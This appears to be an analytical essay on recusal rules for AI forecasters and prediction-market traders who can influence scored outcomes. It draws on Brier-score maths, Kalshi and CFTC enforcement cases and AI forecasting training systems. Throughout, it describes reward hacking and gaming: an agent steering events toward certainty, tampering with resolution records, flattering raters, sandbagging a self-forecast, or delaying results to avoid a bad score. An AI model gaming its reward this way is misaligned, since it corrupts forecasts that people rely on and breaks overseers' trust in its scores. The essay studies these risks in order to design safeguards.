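# Recusal Rules for AI Agents Scored on Outcomes They Can Influence

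## What it means to be scored on an outcome you can influence

Recusal means removing a party from reward, scoring or judgment on a matter because that party has a stake in it or can affect it. The word comes from the courts, where a judge steps down from a case that involves a relative or a business partner. Sports leagues follow the same principle when they forbid players from betting on their own matches. AI developers now face a version of this problem because they reward and grade some systems on events in the world, and a system that acts in the world, or whose answers people read, may be able to change those events.

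A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input text into an output text. Training sets these parameters. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the model produces many answers, a formula or a judge gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In evaluation, developers use the same sort of number to measure how good a model is, without changing its parameters. But a developer who tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has selected for whatever produced that score, much as training would have.

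In forecasting, the reward has to come from events rather than from an answer key, which would work for arithmetic. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model looks up evidence on unresolved questions, forecasts the answers, and receives its reward once the answers are known.

### The Brier score

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need a formula that gives partial credit. The most familiar is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If *q* is the forecast probability and *y* is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the score is −(*q* − *y*)². Scores range from −1, the worst, to 0, the best. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language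 Models* (2025) treats the Brier score as one of the most direct rewards for training a model to forecast.

Suppose the event's true probability is *p*. Averaged over the two possible outcomes, the forecaster expects

−*p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is a penalty for reporting anything other than *p*, and it is zero only when *q* = *p*. The forecaster therefore expects the best score from reporting *p* honestly, and a formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The first term measures how uncertain the event is, which a forecaster cannot change without affecting the event. The theory assumes that the forecaster has no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person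 paying for the forecast can influence the event.

If the forecaster can influence the event, the first term also affects its incentives. When an event has probability 0.5, an honest forecaster reports 0.5 and expects a score of −0.25. If the forecaster first pushes the probability to 0.95 and then reports 0.95, the expected score is −(0.95 × 0.05), or −0.0475, a gain of 0.2025 from making the event more predictable. Pushing the probability down to 0.05 and reporting 0.05 earns the same gain, so the Brier score is the same for causing a factory fire or a ceasefire as for preventing it. Hudson (2024) makes the general point in *Joint Scoring Rules* that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the odds are more extreme, so a forecaster with influence has an incentive to push the odds toward an extreme.

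Knowledge can improve a score as much as influence can. Suppose there are a hundred questions, half with a true probability of 0.95 and half with 0.05. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart says 0.5 every time and averages a score of −0.25. One who has done the research and can tell them apart averages −0.0475. That score is indistinguishable from the score of a forecaster who knew nothing and pushed a hundred even-odds events towards certainty.

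### Four channels of influence

An agent's score on an outcome depends on what happens, the record used to determine what happened, which action or question is scored, and often someone who judges the result. The agent can influence its score through any of these.

A person can influence an outcome they have predicted by acting on it, as when an employee bets colleagues that the office move will be late and then delays the lease paperwork. The forecast alone can also change the outcome. *Predictions Affecting Outcomes*, Shah and Steinhardt's notes for a forecasting course, distinguishes these two routes. Predictions give people information that changes their behaviour, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, give them a financial reason to make it occur.

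Changing the record of an event is sometimes much easier than changing the event. In April 2026 a trader on the prediction market Polymarket staked $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64°F on April 15, and made $21,398 when a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport registered a sudden spike. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), no other station in the area recorded the spike, and online sleuths suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that the French weather service inspected the station and then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Nobody had established at that point what happened to the sensor. It was the market's resolution source, meaning that its readings decided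 how the bet was settled, so warming a few cubic centimetres of air around it would have been enough. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, described weather as something humans have very little control over. That is true of the weather, but people have more control over a thermometer's reading.

When a score is someone's opinion, that person can be influenced. A taxi driver who asks for five stars after a rough ride may get a higher rating without having improved the ride. An AI system whose answers people rate for quality can likewise raise its score by flattering the raters.

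The last channel, the choice of what gets scored, is the least obvious because every individual score may be accurate. A surgeon can improve a mortality rate by operating better or by declining the patients most likely to die. New York publishes death rates for some heart operations. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 66% of the state's cardiac surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a bypass on a high-risk patient than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. Only the bypass counted in the published figures. These were stated intentions, but several studies also found lower rates of bypass and similar procedures among high-risk patients in states with mandatory reporting.

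### Influence and inside information

People often confuse influence with inside information, which is non-public knowledge of an outcome. NPR mentions a trader who appears to have profited from knowing in advance about pardons that President Biden granted in his final hours in office. If so, the trader had inside information but no influence over the pardons. Other traders have good reason to object, since they were betting against someone who already knew the outcome. But the scoring rule still works for this trader, because an honest report still scores best and the extra knowledge improves the forecast. Influence breaks the rule's assumption that the forecaster cannot change the outcome. The official who decides on a pardon has both inside information and influence, and can bet first and decide afterwards.

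AI systems need different safeguards for access to private data than for power over events. A model that reads a company's unpublished sales figures may forecast its earnings very well without affecting them, while a model that sets the company's prices affects its earnings even if it has never seen the accounts.

### Performative prediction and the self-consistent forecast

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with authority and reach would set off activity that invalidated it. Similarly, a traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, which makes the prediction less accurate. A prediction can also make itself more likely to come true, as when a video site predicts that a visitor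 will like a clip and displays it prominently, making the visitor more likely to watch it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

When a forecast influences the event it predicts, the probability that held before publication is out of date as soon as people read the forecast, so it is not obvious what an honest forecaster should publish. The usual standard is a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. If *R*(*q*) is the probability of the event once people have read the forecast *q*, a self-consistent forecast satisfies *R*(*q*) = *q*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell a proof from the 1950s that at least one such forecast exists whenever *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the probability of the event.

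Sometimes no forecast is right, because the response to it jumps at a threshold. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised Covid example: officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing reliably prevents them. Few cases then follow a forecast above one half, and many follow a forecast at or below it.

Other questions have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI forecasting a run on a bank, with readers deciding from the forecast whether to withdraw their money. They set the probability of a run after a forecast of *q* to *R*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9), which makes 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 self-consistent. The Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0.1, which probably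 leaves the bank standing, to 0.9, which probably ruins it, because both have an expected score of −0.09. The highest expected score under this formula is −0.054, for a forecast of 1. That forecast overstates the danger, since the probability of a run is then 0.946, and also causes most of it.

The gap between the best-scoring report and the honest one also occurs outside this artificial example. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single self-consistent forecast in which some other report scores higher. They also proved that under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent. Errors above 5 to 10% were common in their simulations, which also used a toy setting.

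Self-consistency is a modest standard. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can always find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however people respond to them. Perdomo also showed that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes, so they can be useless even though they meet the standard.

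Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split success at prediction into learning, which means fitting the forecast to the world as it stands, and steering, which means changing the world to fit the forecast. In the 0.5-to-0.95 case, a forecast of 0.95 would have an average loss of 0.4525 if the agent left the world unaltered, compared with 0.25 for an honest forecast of 0.5. Moving the event reduces the loss by 0.405, so the forecast's whole advantage comes from steering.

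### Influence without a motive

Training can teach a model to steer outcomes even if the model has no goals and does not represent its readers at all. Suppose a model answers thousands of questions about the coming month, and by chance some of its answers use wording that alarms readers into doing what it forecast. Those answers score a little better on average, so training makes answers like them more common. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes a milder form of the same weakness: a lucky guess can be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong, so rewards based only on outcomes may reinforce shortcuts. Steering is a more reliable shortcut than luck. Selection among finished models can also favour steering. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after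 deployment would create pressure to steer the world.

The argument applies only if an answer can affect the outcome before the outcome is scored. A model trained only on last year's elections cannot have gained anything by influencing them. Hudson sees two ways the problem could still return. The model may carry a habit of maximising its score into a setting where its answers do have effects, or it may search possible answers for the one with the highest expected score, and a thorough search would find answers that influence the outcome. Both are possibilities rather than measured frequencies, and they are a greater concern for more capable models.

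### Tasks and measurements

Most AI systems ought to influence the outcomes that determine their reward. A company that uses a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) to repair a program wants the agent to make the program work, so it would be absurd to exclude the agent from reward because it can affect that outcome. The agent can still cheat, for instance by editing the tests instead of the program, but that is reward tampering and requires other defences.

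The difficulty arises when people use the score as a measure of knowledge or judgment. If they ask the same agent for the probability that it will finish the repair by Friday, and reward it with the Brier score, it can report 5%, do nothing all week and receive −0.0025, close to the perfect score of 0. The task depends on the agent's power over the outcome, but that power makes the outcome worthless as a test of the agent's forecast.

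Some predictions are meant to change the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the case of medical risk, where the purpose of predicting an illness is to prevent it, and Perdomo calls this sort of influence "a feature, not a bug" of social prediction. The influence is desirable, but a score for accuracy can penalize it. Say a model correctly puts an untreated patient's risk at 0.8, and treatment then brings the risk down to 0.1. The model's expected Brier score is −0.58, worse than the −0.16 it would have been if the doctors had ignored the warning. A model trained on this score would learn to favour warnings that doctors ignore. A hospital can reward the model for healthier patients or for accurate forecasts of untreated risk, and it needs to decide which before it chooses a scoring formula.

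### Party, question or formula

When the score really is a measurement, a rule can change three different things, which discussions of recusal often confuse. Excluding a party leaves the question open to everyone else. Trader bans on prediction markets work this way, but they lose the excluded party's knowledge, which may be the best available. For example, a rule against ministers betting on cabinet decisions keeps out the people who know most about those decisions.

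Excluding a question removes it from everyone's score. Some jurisdictions dropped heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood, from their published mortality figures. Leivaditis and colleagues report that surgeons and hospitals then became less inclined to avoid risky cases, though concern remains about other high-risk groups. No surgeon had to stop treating patients in cardiogenic shock, but the public figures no longer show how well anyone treats them.

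The remaining option is to keep the party and the question but change how the score is computed. Polymarket did this in a small way when it switched its Paris contracts to a sensor at Le Bourget airport. Erasure is a more radical version that scores an AI system only on answers that nobody reads. Forecasters can also make their predictions conditional. In the Covid example, "few cases with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues show that this makes a correct forecast possible again, but that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail in general to get forecasters to report it, because the forecaster can affect which condition comes about and therefore which half of the forecast gets scored.

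New scoring formulas can also be expensive. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules give forecasters no reason to act against the interests of the person paying them. In the worst case, that person pays a multiple of the ordinary price, and the multiple grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

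## Prediction markets: banning traders who can affect the event

At least one large US prediction market, Kalshi, forbids bets by anyone who can influence the event. The bets are event contracts, which *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) describes as contracts whose value depends on whether a specified event happens. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to profit by buying the contract, and one who thinks it is less likely can buy the opposite side, "No", for about 70 cents.

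The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates the US futures market, including exchanges like Kalshi. Trading on CFTC-registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the agency's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

A trader who can influence an event has a slightly different incentive from a forecaster with a Brier score. The forecaster gains by making the event nearly certain in either direction, while the trader gains most by causing an outcome the market priced as unlikely. Suppose a contract trades at 5 cents, the true probability is 5%, and someone buys 10,000 contracts for $500. Without influence, the buyer's expected profit is zero. If the buyer can make the event happen, the contracts pay $10,000, a profit of $9,500. Had the price been 95 cents, making the event happen would have earned only $500 on the same number of contracts.

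### Rule 5.17(z)

Kalshi excludes these traders under Rule 5.17(z) of its exchange rules, which is quoted in full in its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) against a US Senate candidate in Virginia. The rule bars any trader who is a "decision maker" for the event or has any direct or indirect influence on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Even an attempted trade is a violation. Kalshi does not have to show that the trader used the influence, meant to use it, lied to anyone or made money. This makes the rule a conflict class, a category defined in advance that excludes people without inquiry into their motives.

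The Virginia case shows how early the rule applies. In November 2025 Kalshi had a market on who would run for public office and listed the man as one of the options. He placed ten orders in it over two days, about two months before he announced his candidacy, so he was betting on his own decision. Six days after the announcement he made two trades in the market on the Democratic nomination, then promoted the market on social media. Even a candidate who can't guarantee a win can guarantee a loss by withdrawing. Kalshi suspended him for five years and imposed a penalty of $6,229.30, plus any profits.

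Read literally, the rule also bars every Democratic voter in Virginia from that market, since each has a tiny influence on the nomination. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) calls the rule far broader than anything in the federal statute or the CFTC's regulations, and warns that it could catch traders unaware. The people Kalshi has publicly punished for trading on events they could influence had much more influence than a voter does. The rule sets no minimum level of influence, so in practice the compliance department sets one.

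A neighbouring rule, 5.17(y), covers inside information. It also bars employees of a "source agency", the organisation whose data or announcements settle the contract. Kalshi's page on prohibited trading groups all of these people under "insider trading", and press reports follow its usage. This suits an exchange that wants to exclude them all, but it hides an important legal difference.

### Deception and influence in US law

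US law treats insider trading as a form of deception. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, which dates from 1942, forbids fraud and deceit in the purchase or sale of securities such as shares. It does not mention insiders, and the courts built insider-trading law on it by asking whom the trader had deceived. In 1997 the Supreme Court considered the case of James O'Hagan, a lawyer who had bought shares in a company that a client of his firm was planning to take over. O'Hagan owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares, but he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using their information, which the Court accepted as fraud. The Court added that he would not have deceived them or violated the rule if he had told them what he was going to do.

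The CFTC's Rule 180.1 takes the same approach to commodities and swaps, a legal category that covers many event contracts. It forbids intentional or reckless manipulation and fraud (Foley & Lardner, 2026).

This works well when a trader has taken information from somebody else. In April 2026 the CFTC brought its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, against a soldier who had helped plan the operation that removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the complaint alleges that he used classified information to trade on Polymarket and made more than $404,000. In another case, a White House teleprompter operator saw President Trump's speeches in advance and bet on which words they would contain. He made $107,500, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had to repay all of it and pay a $65,000 penalty.

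George Santos, a former congressman, is a harder case for this body of law because the information was his own. Kalshi had a market on whether he would attend the State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. According to Akin Gump's account of the CFTC's order, Santos bought Yes contracts from February 12 and then, early on February 22, asked his followers on X whether to wear a muted or a bedazzled suit to the speech. The Yes price rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, which raised the Yes price again, and about 40 minutes later he started buying No contracts. On the day of the speech he posted that he had not planned to watch it on an airport television. The No price rose, and he sold those contracts too.

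Santos could not misappropriate his own travel plans, and he owed nobody a duty to keep them secret. That is presumably why the CFTC charged him with manipulation rather than insider trading, its first manipulation case in a prediction market. Akin Gump's lawyers point out that one of his staff who learned of a cancelled flight and traded on it could have faced an insider-trading charge. Insider-trading law is therefore easier to apply to someone who overhears a plan than to the person who makes it.

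Santos settled without admitting wrongdoing. He agreed to repay about $17,500 in profits, pay a penalty of the same size and accept a three-year trading ban. Kalshi separately banned him permanently and imposed a penalty of $71,356, citing Rule 5.17(z) and several other rules in its *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026).

Manipulation law caught Santos because he posted. Suppose he had said nothing, bought No contracts and stayed home. If he had changed his plans to win the bet, the CFTC might still have called it manipulation, but it would have had to prove why he missed the speech. If he had never planned to go, there would have been little to charge. Rule 5.17(z) forbids the trade in both cases, without requiring proof of why he stayed home.

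The CFTC's enforcement division has tried to fit influence into the older categories. Its advisory of February 25, which appears in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026), discusses the first two cases that Kalshi made public. The division wrote that an editor for a YouTube channel who bet on its videos had potentially misappropriated confidential information. It also wrote that a candidate for governor of California who bet on his own race had potentially used a manipulative scheme or committed fraud. The argument about the editor is easy to follow, but it is hard to see whom the candidate deceived, since he appeared in social media videos making the trades.

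### How Kalshi caught them

Kalshi caught him through the same videos. Its compliance team contacted the candidate on the day they appeared, in May 2025, and he acknowledged that he had broken the rules. Kalshi suspended him for five years and imposed a penalty of $2,246.36, including $246.36 in repayment connected with the trades. The newsletter nexteventhorizon complained in *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* that Kalshi announced the ban nine months after the newsletter had reported the bet.

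Kalshi's surveillance system flagged the YouTube editor's near-perfect record on bets that the market had considered unlikely to pay, and other users, who can see the trading data, sent in tips about the same activity. Investigators then found out where he worked. Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) lists a penalty of $20,397.58, including $5,397.58 in profits, and a two-year suspension. It cites the rule on inside information and his failure to cooperate, but not 5.17(z). An editor may well have influence, since he can sometimes cut or keep the word that settles a bet. Statistics can identify a trader who wins too often, but the trading record would look the same whether he knew the outcome or caused it. Investigators need facts about the person to tell which.

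In April 2026 Kalshi published notices against three more candidates. Kalshi said that a system it had introduced to block politicians from trading on their own elections had flagged all three. One was the man in Virginia. The other two, a Democrat running for Congress in Minnesota and a Republican running in Texas, settled for $539.85 and $784.20 respectively and accepted five-year suspensions. Each had bought less than $100 of contracts, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Investigators confirmed the identities with account information and public sources, and Kalshi referred none of the three to the CFTC or the Justice Department.

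Kalshi noticed Santos's trading and investigated it. Reuters' *Prediction market startup Kalshi permanently bans ex-US lawmaker Santos from trading* (2026) says that the exchange reported him to the Justice Department in June.

Most of these people were easy to catch. The candidates traded on their own names, and two of them advertised it. An official who bets through a cousin would be much harder to find, and the published cases don't show how many have done so. False alarms are also a burden. Semafor reported that, according to a Kalshi executive, the vast majority of flagged trades turn out to be innocent.

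Kalshi has responded by collecting more information about its customers. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) says that Kalshi already checks customers' identities before they can trade and reports trades to the CFTC daily. In June 2026, it announced that it would ask for traders' employers in markets that its risk scores mark as vulnerable. The aim is to find "presumptive insiders" and block them before they trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Kalshi Moves to Screen Potential Insiders Before Trades Are Placed*. Kalshi's example was a market on whether OpenAI or Anthropic would go public first. An accountant at either company might know the date, while the chief executive can help choose it. A block based on employer excludes both without Kalshi having to determine whether a trader knows the date or can influence it. It doesn't exclude an outside banker or a government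 official who could delay the listing.

Federal rules are moving the same way. On November 23, the CFTC finalized a data reporting rule for certain event contracts (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The rule will apply from January 29, 2027 and will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

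### Banning the question

A trader ban works only if the exchange can identify the people who can influence the event, and there may be many of them. Akin Gump notes that few people can move a public company's share price, whereas an event contract may depend on an ordinary person's decision, which many people around that person may influence. The market also gives strangers a reason to bribe or pester whoever decides. Removing the contract takes away the incentive for all of these people to interfere, including those nobody has thought of, but it also removes the forecast.

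Mention contracts, which depend on whether someone says a particular word, are probably the clearest candidates for removal. The speaker can settle the bet in a second, at no cost, and a speechwriter can do so almost as easily. CFTC guidance had emphasised that contracts depending on one person or a small group may be easier to manipulate. Many mention contracts were still available in August, when Akin Gump was writing, and CFTC staff issued an advisory on them in September 2026.

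The CFTC's main power to ban questions instead depends on their subject matter. Federal law lets it prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2024 the agency proposed to treat every contract in those categories as prohibited. It withdrew that plan in February 2026 and in June proposed to judge the contracts individually, weighing factors such as the value of the price information and the threat to market integrity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) concluded that many sports contracts would survive, but that the agency remained particularly concerned about those that are easier to manipulate.

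The CFTC approved the final version on December 4, 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that it keeps the case-by-case review and takes effect 60 days after official publication. Under the rule, a contract "involves" a listed activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. A separate advertising rule, which the agency proposed the day before and has not finalized, would restrict undisclosed promotion by influencers.

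Under this rule, manipulability counts against a contract only if the contract falls into one of the listed categories. A bet on whether a politician will attend a speech is not about war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or crime, so the public-interest power does not cover it, even if the politician could easily rig it. A separate part of the same statute does cover such bets, because it allows exchanges to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. But the exchange makes the first judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that, since a change in the law in 2000, an exchange can certify that a new contract complies and list it without CFTC review. Because exchanges earn fees from trading, they have a financial interest in deciding that a contract is not too easy to rig.

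Members of Congress have introduced bills of both kinds. The PREDICT Act would bar the president, members of Congress, their families and some senior officials from trading on specific political events. The Stop Corrupt Bets Act would instead ban contracts on elections, war or government activity. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counted more than ten bills on prediction markets between January and late April 2026.

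Whether to exclude the people who can affect an event or drop the question depends on how many people can decide the outcome and how much anyone needs the forecast. Millions of people decide a national election, and a good forecast of it is useful to businesses and governments, so it makes sense to exclude the candidates and keep the market. If the question is whether a man will go to a speech, he alone decides the outcome and hardly anyone needs the forecast, so little is lost by dropping the question.

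### Changing the record

Neither type of ban does much to stop a stranger from heating a weather sensor with a hairdryer. The suspected tampering with the Paris sensor required no office, employer or inside knowledge, so a list of conflicted people would have to include everyone who could walk up to it.

In a second suspicious case, in November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, found that its online map of the war in Ukraine had briefly shown a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad that had not taken place. Polymarket was using the map to settle a contract on the town. The institute described the edit as unauthorised and removed it. The timing made a bet the obvious explanation, but the institute did not identify who was responsible in its statement. If the editor worked there and held the contract, a ban on trading by source-agency staff would have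 covered the bet, assuming the exchange knew where its customer worked.

In both cases, a single record decided the outcome. A weather contract could instead settle on the median reading of three stations, so someone would have to tamper with two of them to control the result.

### The case for letting insiders trade

Every trader ban makes prices less accurate, and some economists and lawyers think the loss is too great. The law professor Henry Manne made the classic argument in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that when insiders can buy, the price moves sooner towards what it would be if everyone knew what they know. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the main early advocates of prediction markets, has made a similar argument for those markets. It is stronger there because producing a forecast is much of the reason for having the market. The CFTC defends event contracts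 partly because their prices contain useful information.

The usual reply is that this accuracy comes at other traders' expense. People who expect to lose to insiders offer worse prices or leave, and a market with few traders may become less accurate. How much this matters probably varies from market to market. But Manne's basic point holds for a trader who knows the outcome but doesn't influence it. The teleprompter operator's bets probably made prices better predictors of what the president was about to say.

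The defence that insiders make prices more accurate does not extend to a trader who causes the event, because that trader makes the earlier price wrong for everyone who relied on it. Suppose a contract trades at 5 cents when the true probability is 5%. As a forecast, that price has an expected Brier score of −0.0475, the best available. If a trader buys and then causes the event, the same price scores −0.9025. The trader's buying does push the price towards $1, but it corrects an error that the trader created, whereas an insider who only has information improves a price that was already wrong.

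Santos's trades fit the argument even less well. He profited by moving the price back and forth, and talked up his attendance shortly before betting against it. A trader who controls the event does best by first convincing everyone that he will do the opposite of what he plans. People who only have information about the event can spread false rumours too, but the public has more reason to believe someone about his own plans.

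The defence has some force for people who can influence the event, because their intentions are often the most valuable information available. A candidate, for example, knows best whether they are about to withdraw. Letting candidates trade would bring that knowledge into the price, but it would also let them profit from withdrawing.

Where everyone agrees which outcome is good, an exchange could compromise by letting traders who can affect the event bet only on that outcome. For example, a project's engineers could bet only that it will finish on time. US securities law treats company executives similarly. Boards pay executives in stock so that they will use their great influence to help the company succeed, but the law forbids them to sell its shares short, which would pay them if the price fell. The engineers' bets would be less useful as forecasts, because they could express doubt only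 by not betting. The approach also doesn't help with elections, where people disagree about which outcome is good.

### AI agents as traders

Rule 5.17(z) applies to a "Trader" and does not mention AI. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded exchanges and other regulated firms that their existing obligations still apply when they use AI, so the ordinary rules remain in place for a program that trades on someone's behalf.

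Only some of those rules apply easily to an AI agent. Fraud under Rule 180.1 requires intent or recklessness, and it is unclear how a court would find either in a model that had learned from its rewards to post misleading messages before it traded. The account's owner might not have known the model was doing this. A ban based on influence avoids the problem because it doesn't require proof of intent.

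That ban is hard to enforce against AI agents. Kalshi's screening relies on names, employers and lists of candidates, so an agent that trades through a customer's account would show up as the customer. Suppose the same model also answers questions for millions of people, or sets prices for a company named in a contract. The model or the firm that runs it would then have the influence, but the account holder's name and job would not reveal it.

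## AI forecasters trained on live events, with no such ban

A developer can reward a model for correct forecasts without giving it a market account. No exchange supervises this training, so no rule like Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) applies unless the developer writes one into the training system.

### A day in FutureWorld

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that runs on a daily cycle. It collects material on coming events from 72 websites and turns it into yes-or-no questions using rules and templates. A typical question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on April 18. A language model removes unsuitable questions, leaving about 2,047 a day. The system keeps 500 of them, balancing the subject areas and avoiding near-duplicates.

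At 20:00 the model in training receives the 500 questions, all of which should have answers by the next evening. It makes four separate attempts at each question and must search the web at least once in each attempt before giving a probability. FutureWorld stores the searches and forecasts. At 20:30 the next day it looks up the outcomes, gives each forecast its Brier score and updates the model. An attempt without a valid probability gets −1.

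The updating algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the four attempts at a question. It makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Because all four attempts share one outcome, a change in the event that raised all their scores equally would have no effect on training. But the comparison doesn't remove the incentive to steer. If the model pushed an even-odds event towards certainty in one attempt and forecast accordingly, but reported 0.5 in the other three, that attempt would usually score higher and training would reinforce it.

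Han and colleagues trained three small open models (two Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion) for eight days and tested each day's saved version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and Brier scores improved. So did calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. All three models also did better on a separate benchmark with multiple-choice and numerical questions, where they sometimes beat GPT-5.4 with web search. Steering is very unlikely to explain these gains, since the models' only tool was a search engine.

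### What the filters check

FutureWorld has three filters, which remove questions that nobody could settle from public evidence, questions about trivial outcomes, and questions that are unsafe to release. None of them screens out questions about events that the model in training could affect. The safety filter may remove some questions where influence would be especially dangerous, such as those about violence, but it selects them by subject, much as the CFTC's list of categories does. Han and colleagues discuss misuse of forecasting agents for speculative trading and political targeting, but not forecasters that change the events they forecast.

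FutureWorld could add a fourth filter with very little loss. It already drops about three quarters of the questions that pass the first three filters, just to get down to 500, so it could replace any question the fourth excluded. It also routinely leaves questions out of scoring, discarding an average of 35.65% over five days of observation because they had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time.

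Giving the filter the right information is the harder part. The existing filters use only the question and a short description, which is enough to judge whether a question has a checkable answer. To judge whether a model could influence that answer, a filter would also need to include which tools the model has, who reads its forecasts, and what other work it does. For example, a model that drafts a company's announcements shouldn't be scored on its forecasts of what the company will announce.

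The exclusion also has to come before the forecast. FutureWorld discards unresolved questions afterwards. Its model can only search, so it can't exploit this, but a model that could influence the record could. If such a model had forecast 0.9 and the event didn't happen, it could delay publication of the result past 20:30, which would remove the question from training and avoid a score of −0.81.

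*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoForesight, a newer system that uses 125 news sites to write daily questions about events due the next day. One team of agents searches the web, and another makes predictions from the saved evidence. Outcome rewards adjust only the predicting team's parameters. The searching team improves through written skills that the system extracts from past searches, and the judge that rates behaviour doesn't see how the questions resolved. The researchers split the teams because live search results change over time, which makes training on them unreliable. The split also happens to limit influence over outcomes, because outcome rewards don't directly train the agents that search the web. It doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since EvoForesight ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, a weekly forecasting leaderboard.

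### Questions about the past

Training on events that are already over avoids the problem. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions that had already resolved and tested it on 265 later ones. The model must forecast as if it were 7 to 90 days before each question resolved. It can search the web, read pages, consult old versions of Wikipedia articles and look up financial data.

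The main danger in this setup is that the model finds the answer, which is a problem of inside information rather than influence. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove material dated after the cutoff and use another model, Claude Haiku, to reject anything else that reveals the outcome. These filters can be overcautious. In one published transcript, about whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran, they blocked a Wikipedia article on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal. FutureWorld doesn't need such filters because it asks about events that haven't happened yet.

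The reward was the Brier score plus one, which creates the same incentives as the Brier score itself. Declining to answer earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 that a forecast of 50% always earns, so the model could not improve its average by skipping difficult questions.

Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. Its average Brier score was −0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at −0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. All five scored worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores −0.25, and worse than Polymarket's own prices, which scored −0.189.

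Replaying old news is a compromise between past and live questions. *FutureSim* (2026) gives an agent a news archive that grows one day at a time, so the agent can revise its forecasts and see its score as questions resolve, although the outcomes are already fixed. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains research agents on dated past events and uses each outcome to score decisions made at several dates. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cautions that researchers still need to check whether replay results agree with live performance.

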